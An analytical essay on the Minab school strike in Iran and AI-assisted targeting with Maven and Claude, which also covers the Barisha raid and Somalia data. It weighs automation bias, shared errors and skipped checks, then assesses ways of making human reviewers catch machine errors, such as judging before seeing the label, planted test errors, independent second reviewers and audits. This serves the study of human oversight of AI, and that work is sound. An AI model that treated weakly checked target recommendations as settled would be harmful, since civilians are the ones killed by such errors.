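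According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer about four months after the attack, gives a similar account from a US official. The official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed targets did not know. The Los Angeles Times and the AP may have spoken to the same official. Still, if each reviewer went back to the same old record, one would expect repeated reviews to change nothing.

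The military also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which could have caught the mistake independently. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the centre's staff, which Bryant says stopped its work updating the list.

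### From warning to approval

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings before the strike that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". CNN cited three sources, according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). Two of them said the commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform.

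It is unclear whether any warning concerned this building specifically. Adil Haque, a law professor whom Reed quotes, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If most of the list carried the same alert, commanders would have had no special reason to worry about one building in Minab, but they would have had good reason to expect that some entry on the list was wrong.

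Accounts of the nomination differ. The New York Times reported that the DIA passed Central Command a code that labelled the school building as a military target, and that officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates. The Post reported that the Maven Smart System suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts could be true if the officers worked in Maven, but neither newspaper says they did.

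It is also unclear what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building. In Wolf's terms, the first would be a mistake of classification and the second a mistake of identification. The label that The New York Times describes suggests a mistake of classification. If so, the missile hit the building its planners had chosen, and more careful aiming would not have saved anyone.

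Several people should then have looked at the file. A former senior defence official told the Post that legal advisers review targets and a three-star commander usually approves them, but nobody has said publicly who approved this one. Reviewers would normally also have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti's 2026 Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they noticed anything odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. That comparison was the check most likely to reveal the new walls, but it happened only if somebody already suspected a change, and reviewers who relied on the old record had little reason to suspect one.

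American doctrine also includes a separate, optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command did it.

### What part did AI play?

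People suspected AI almost at once, partly because Maven was running with the help of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The investigators considered this possibility early. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They thought it was a common kind of human mistake in war.

A week later, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the people who had built the target lists. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on an American list for a long time, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

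The sources are probably right about where the mistake began. The argument about what AI could have found is weaker, because it concerns software told to search the internet or compare images. Nomination software that reads an old database will repeat the old label. Albergotti also wrote before CNN reported the warnings and before Bloomberg published its account of the Pentagon's inquiry.

In September, Bloomberg reported on the inquiry's findings, citing officials familiar with it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the findings as a chain of failures involving outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted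 Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because people could have put a false entry in the database, or failed to correct it, and Maven could then have picked it out and moved it up the list. A former senior official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. If it had been, the software repeated an old human nomination and brought the site to the top of a commander's screen with fresh coordinates and a priority.

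That contribution could still have mattered, because an analyst who would recognize a ten-year-old entry as old in the database might mistake it for a new finding in a new, ranked list. Whether it looked new at Central Command depends on what Maven displayed, which no public account describes.

Claude's role is also unclear. The New York Times reported that it does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, while The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

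David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is very likely true, and nobody in the dispute has seriously suggested that Maven launched the missile. But the human decision was the safeguard, and it failed. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that in the war as a whole the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

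### Automation bias, a shared error or a skipped check?

There is a strong case for calling this a *shared error*, because the DIA's label, Central Command's coordinates and the reviewers' approval all seem to go back to one outdated record. Each person who agreed with that record added no new information, much as the Patriot crew gained none by querying a transponder that had stopped working.

The New York Times compares Minab to the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999, long before Maven. The CIA had given the military false targeting data based partly on old maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". No nomination software was involved, so this kind of mistake can happen without automation bias towards such software.

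"Shared error" only partly describes the Minab case, because recent satellite images existed and the reviewers did not have to rely on the old record. The New York Times reports that when the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. If CNN's sources are right, commanders also knew that the data was old. The reviewers shared the database's error because nobody made them check other sources.

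If CNN's account is accurate, this makes the decision to skip a check the more important failure. CNN's sources may have had reasons to blame commanders, especially if they worked for an agency whose database was at fault. But others also criticized the strike. In The Intercept (2026), a government official called it "colossal negligence", and Bryant described it as a failure of fundamental targeting standards.

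A rough estimate suggests that commanders had time to re-check every target, at least for the first day. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a recent image of a site with the one behind its record, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The Israeli military said that the United States and Israel had already spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. The half-hour is a guess, some sites would take much longer, and the staff may have been overloaded, as the Post's source thought possible. But the two countries chose when to start the war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and on these assumptions the check seems to have been feasible.

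*Automation bias* is possible but unproven. The "heavy reliance" described by the officials Bloomberg cited could mean automation bias, with reviewers trusting Maven's recommendations and no longer looking for themselves. It could also mean only that the military ran a very large campaign through the software and would have approved the same old records just as readily from a printed list. Commanders might also have skipped the re-vetting because Maven's output looked so complete, in which case the bias would have affected their decision rather than an analyst's.

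Each explanation would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers did fewer checks on sites that Maven recommended than on equally old entries that people proposed | Reviewers accepted old entries just as readily before they had Maven |
| Shared error | Everyone who reviewed the site saw only the old record or copies of it | Someone opened a recent image or the 2019 note before approving the site |
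| Skipped check | A commander saw the warning and ordered staff to proceed without re-vetting | The warning never reached the person who decided, or staff re-vetted the site and missed the school |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, if logs showed that a commander had waived the re-vetting and that every later reviewer saw only the old record, then the reviewers of the Minab target would all have shared the same error, and skipping the check would have let it through. That seems the most likely explanation on the public evidence. More sceptical analysts might have helped a little, but only if they had been given time to look for a newer picture.

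Much of the evidence in the table probably exists. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN article by Cohen, reports that investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike and that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. Central Command's chief said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers were still demanding the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), and EconoTimes reports that the Pentagon had not published them by 23 October. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

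Cohen's sources also said that the military had not ordered the last stage of its usual assessment after a strike, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews revealed, which was more worrying because the campaign was still going on. Similarly, the Army had failed to pass on the warning from Jordan before the Patriot shootdowns.

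The answer could also affect who is legally responsible. EconoTimes reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still assessing its legality from the available evidence in mid-November. On Coco's analysis, a commander who went ahead knowing the labels were unreliable might be easier to convict than an analyst who honestly believed a label.

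### The vehicle at Barisha

The software may have repeated an old mistake in Minab, but in the other well-documented case it detected a new target. One night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound, and nobody watching had noticed them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, reports that Maven's image-recognition software detected their vehicle and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

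Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers who had bought coffee on the way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

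Even if Barakat's account is true, Maven may not have been wrong. There was a vehicle on the road, and the fatal mistake would have been judging the people in it to be a threat. No public account specifies whether the software made that judgment, suggested it, or only drew attention to the vehicle. If it only drew attention to the vehicle, a person made the error. Shabibi's phrase "AI-powered attack" goes further than this evidence supports.

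The software may still have been a cause of the deaths, because without its detection nobody would have known the vehicle was there and the helicopters might never have fired. Software that correctly finds more vehicles also gives a commander more chances to misjudge who is inside them, a risk that accuracy rates for object detection do not measure. During a night raid, there are only moments to find out. A commander who believed that fighters might be coming to help al-Baghdadi would have had a reason to act quickly whether or not he trusted Maven, so automation bias is hard to establish here too.

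### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also looked for an effect of AI on civilian harm across many strikes. The US military introduced Maven's algorithms in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where its special forces were stationed. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased afterward, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it.

The second finding is useful because supporters of such systems often predict that they will make strikes more precise. The first does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes, the rules for approving them, where the military attacked and the quality of local reporting can all change from year to year. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the reporter Katrina Manson that Somalia was then "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. If so, permissive rules could have increased the harm with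 or without the software.

A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and similar strikes in the same months that did not. Outsiders can't make it without knowing which strikes used Maven. According to Shabibi, even the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used the algorithms is classified.

### The cases nobody hears about

Minab and Barisha came to light for unusual reasons. At Minab, more than a hundred children died in a building that satellites had photographed for years, and a video showed an American type of missile hitting the base next door. At Barisha, a survivor talked to a reporter, and Maven's role became public only seven years later, in Manson's book. A wrong strike that hit an empty warehouse, or killed a single family where reporters could not go, would probably never attract this attention.

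The number of strikes is therefore weak evidence of how rare such mistakes are. American forces had hit 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, according to the Post. If Minab were the only wrong approval among them, the error rate would be about 0.02%. But nobody outside the military has checked the other 5,499. If 1% of those relied on records as wrong as the one for Minab, there would be about 55 more wrong approvals, and most of the buildings hit might have been empty.

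Cases where reviewers caught a wrong nomination are even harder to find. If an analyst notices a playground in a new picture and removes the building from the list, there is no strike for journalists to investigate. The military has little reason to announce that it nearly bombed a school, and may classify the details because they would reveal how it finds its targets. The Patriot battery that held its fire in 2003 is a rare case that became public.

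Two armies can have the same number of publicly known wrong strikes even if reviewers in one catch four times as many errors. Suppose each army has 100 wrong nominations. Reviewers in the first reject 80, so it makes 20 wrong strikes, while reviewers in the second reject 20, so it makes 80. The first army fights where reporters can work, and one of its 20 wrong strikes becomes public. The second fights somewhere more remote, and one of its 80 becomes public. The public then knows of one wrong strike by each army and none of the errors that reviewers caught.

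## Which changes to the review help people catch machine errors?

An army that wants its reviewers to catch more errors can change when they see the software's answer, what they compare it with, or who checks it next.

Adding a human check does not always improve on the machine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People generally did better with AI help than without it, but on average the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created something.

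In two experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone only when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In one, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the other, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI's advice is bad.

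If software becomes better than analysts at recognising trucks, asking them to recheck every label could make the labels less accurate overall. The same analysts could still help a great deal in judging whether a family lives in a building, if they had evidence the software lacked. Average accuracy includes the cases where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how many of its errors people caught.

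### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to hide the software's label until the analyst has recorded what she thinks the object is. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to swap to reduce the carbohydrates. Some decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

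However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Many analysts would probably switch such a feature off if they could. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking.

Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer may make people more willing to disagree with the machine without making them better at knowing when to. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An army that cares most about false approvals might still have analysts judge first, but it should expect them to reject some real targets.

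Recording an answer first did not slow the radiologists down. A cell could easily have analysts do the same with footage of a truck by first showing it without the software's box. The analysts would still know that the software had flagged something, so the cell would have to mix in footage of yards the software had not flagged. Hiding the software's answer is much harder with a finished target file, because the file is that answer. To judge first, an analyst would have to read the original reports, which could take hours.

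### Planting known mistakes

In threat image projection, airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a gun or a knife into the image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the machine displays a message that the weapon was a test. This measures how often screeners catch weapons and makes weapons less rare on the screen.

Short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback could help analysts miss fewer rare targets. The best evidence comes from experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues published in 2007, in which this was the only remedy that worked. After the practice, people missed fewer targets when these became rare again and the feedback stopped, though they also raised more false alarms.

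If a cell reviews 400 nominations a day, eight of them wrong, and its supervisors add 20 false ones, errors rise from 2% of what analysts see to nearly 7%. After five days the cell has 100 planted cases, enough to estimate the share of errors its analysts catch to within about ten percentage points. Planting errors is the only remedy that also produces this figure, which militaries have not published.

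Supervisors would have to make sure that nobody attacks a planted target. The program would need to withdraw it as soon as the analyst decides, so the test would not cover the legal adviser or the commander. The planted cases would also have to resemble the mistakes that matter. A cell that plants only water trucks will not learn whether its analysts catch former barracks. Planting a former barracks is a fair test only if the analyst could find a recent picture showing that the building is no longer a barracks.

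### A second reviewer, or an opponent

In the earlier example of 100 wrong nominations, half of them based on an outdated database, a second reviewer who used the same database raised the number caught only from 40 to 48. If she used recent images instead and caught 60% of the database errors and 80% of the other errors the first reviewer missed, the total would be 78.

A second analyst must judge the target before seeing the first analyst's verdict, and she needs independent access to the evidence. This remedy therefore takes the most resources. A cell could reserve it for targets that are buildings or people, where a second source matters most, much as the Swedish screening trial gave a second reading to only a tenth of mammograms.

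A cell could instead assign someone to argue that the nomination is wrong. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments, though that unit deals with broad judgments about the enemy, not individual targets. The research is mixed. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that groups produced more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when a member was assigned to disagree. Colleagues can easily discount an objection when they know someone was assigned to make it.

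Software can also play devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues found that a language model that argued against an AI's recommendations could help groups rely on those recommendations more appropriately, without making the work feel much harder. But a language model can argue fluently against good nominations as well as bad ones. A human devil's advocate would be most useful if she could order another drone flight, because a new picture can settle a dispute that argument leaves open.

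### Stopping approvals that rest on old data

A simple check of when anyone had last looked at the school in Minab would have flagged it. The Decoder reports that the imagery was seven years old, and that some American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. A program can easily calculate the age of the last observation, but the value of the check depends on what happens when it finds that the imagery is seven years old.

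A warning that people can click past is weak protection. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. If half the files on a target list carry a warning about old data, analysts will soon ignore it.

Blocking an action works better than warning about it, but a block can delay necessary action. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an almost unavoidable block on prescribing two drugs that interact dangerously. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of alerts in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients. A block on old target data would need a quick way for a named officer to lift it, and a record of each time she did.

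A cell could also adopt a rule that any recorded doubt suspends a target until someone with newer evidence resolves it. An analyst had doubted the Minab record in 2019, yet the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) to the defence secretary. Kaine asked what formal procedures exist for reporting a doubt and for reviewing the target afterwards. The rule would have helped at Minab only if the analyst's note had reached the target database, and The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to that database.

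### What Central Command changed after Minab

Bloomberg published the fullest public account of the American response, and The Yeshiva World summarised it in September. Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to make dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more publicly available information about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

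These changes address the right problem, since an ordinary internet search would have revealed the school. But the account does not include the number of errors the new checks have caught. Maven also can't correct the military's official databases. If nobody updates the old entry, a building that analysts rule out this week could come back as a target next month.

Using one program to check another helps only if the second tends to be right when the first is wrong. Whether it is depends more on its data than on its design. A new model that reads the old database will confirm the old label, even if its design is more advanced. A much simpler program that compares two satellite images could detect a new wall. Two image detectors may still share a weakness if engineers trained both on the same pictures of launchers.

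Public maps are a good independent source because their makers have no stake in target lists. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. An enemy could exploit this by marking a barracks as a school, so a person should investigate any mismatch before deciding whether to reject the target.

To measure how independent the two programs are, a military would have to run the second on cases that the first got wrong. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because if 5% of records are outdated, a program could be right 95% of the time and still miss every outdated one.

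A good machine check could save a lot of time. Suppose it flags 80 of 100 wrong nominations and 45 of 900 good ones. Analysts who spend 20 minutes on each flagged file need about 42 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000. But they might stop looking at the other 875, which still include 20 wrong nominations. In the German screening study, the software showed its alert only after the radiologist had judged the image. Maven could likewise wait until the analyst has judged the nomination.

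### Auditing what reviewers approve and reject

A very low rejection rate can be a sign that reviewers are catching few errors, but a rejection quota would be a bad idea. Analysts who must reject 5% of nominations can meet the quota by rejecting whichever ones are easiest to reject. It is better to have other people thoroughly investigate a random sample of approvals and rejections. If they find no mistakes in 300 random approvals, the true error rate among approvals is probably below 1%.

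An audit can also do harm if commanders treat a good result as permission to stop checking. This reportedly happened in Gaza after the sample of Lavender's selections came out 90% correct. An army would have to keep sampling, because the software and its settings change.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, Lewis said, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse". He added that militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

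The Pentagon has few people to do this work. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), and officials say those who remain may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. A separate office that oversees the responsible use of military AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a review by Congress's auditors reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack, but the administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian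 War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

### Rules proposed in 2026

Oliverio reported on a September hearing at which witnesses doubted that human approval was enough. It appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a notice that lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others.

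Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills, some of which include parts of the remedies above. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain outputs to a person for further review, and Mark Kelly's would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require training in how to question and override military AI, and a repository of failures. The House version would extend the Pentagon's autonomy directive to software that recommends targets.

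According to Just Security, none of the six bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. A cell could therefore comply with most of them while its analysts approve each file from the software's summary. Few of the bills require anyone to report cases where people relied too much on the machine. The two chambers still have to agree on a single defence bill, which usually comes to a vote in December or January.

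Most other proposals concern weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill that would put human oversight of AI weapons into federal law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the law does not clearly prevent such weapons from killing without real human control. The United Nations text that states agreed in September also came out of talks on autonomous weapons.

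ARI has also proposed that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, the only minimum time in these plans. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover urgent defensive systems. Five seconds might let someone stop an obvious mistake by a drone, but it would be useless as a standard for reviewing nominations. Even the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male would have met it. Requiring reviewers to open specific evidence would protect civilians better than requiring a minimum time.

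Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the proposal closest to the problem in a memo in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They want the Pentagon's directive to cover software that recommends targets, with a named person accountable for each engagement, logs that auditors can read, and a careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. They do not define "careful", and a military would need to, because the word could mean a brief glance or hours of checking.

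### What slower review would cost

After three weeks of war in Iran, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The table estimates how much time the remedies would take for a cell that reviews 400 nominations a day. The times are guesses, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Remedy | Extra work each day | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|
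| Recording a judgment before seeing the label | 3 minutes on each of 400 files | 20 |
| Planted false nominations | 20 cases, 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Second reviewer with separate sources | 30 minutes on each of 400 files | 200 |
| Assigned opponent | 1 hour on each of the 40 hardest files | 40 |
| New images for outdated records | 100 files, 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Audit of past decisions | 10 cases, 2 hours each | 20 |

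The total is 335 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Finding 42 qualified people may be hard, even though Maven has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that by 2017 he could barely fill targeting posts. The estimate also leaves out drones and satellites, which may be scarcer than analysts.

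Extra staff can maintain the number of targets a cell approves each day, but each target still waits longer, and that delay is the serious military objection. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and its missile may also kill civilians. Speed is also much of why militaries use the software. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula doubts that a careful process designed for fighting insurgents would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater.

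Suppose software nominates 100 launchers, ten of them wrongly. With a quick look, reviewers catch four of the mistakes. With ten more minutes they catch eight, but 15 of the 90 real launchers escape. The delay is a bad decision if the four wrong strikes it prevents would have hit empty trucks, but it might be a good one if they would have hit full buses, depending on what the 15 launchers go on to hit.

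The calculation is very different for a building, which will still be there tomorrow. Albergotti reports that the Minab compound had probably been on a list compiled over decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. Many of those were probably buildings or bunkers. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. A military that is running out of targets can hardly argue that it had no time to check them. Even a war with China would include fixed targets, such as airfields and ports.

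Fixed targets also need a check shortly before the strike, because people can move into a building while it is on the target list. A commander could therefore require the full review by default and allow a quick one only when somebody has seen the target moving or preparing to fire. She would have to record how often her staff used the exception, because a cell under pressure to strike will treat too many targets as urgent.
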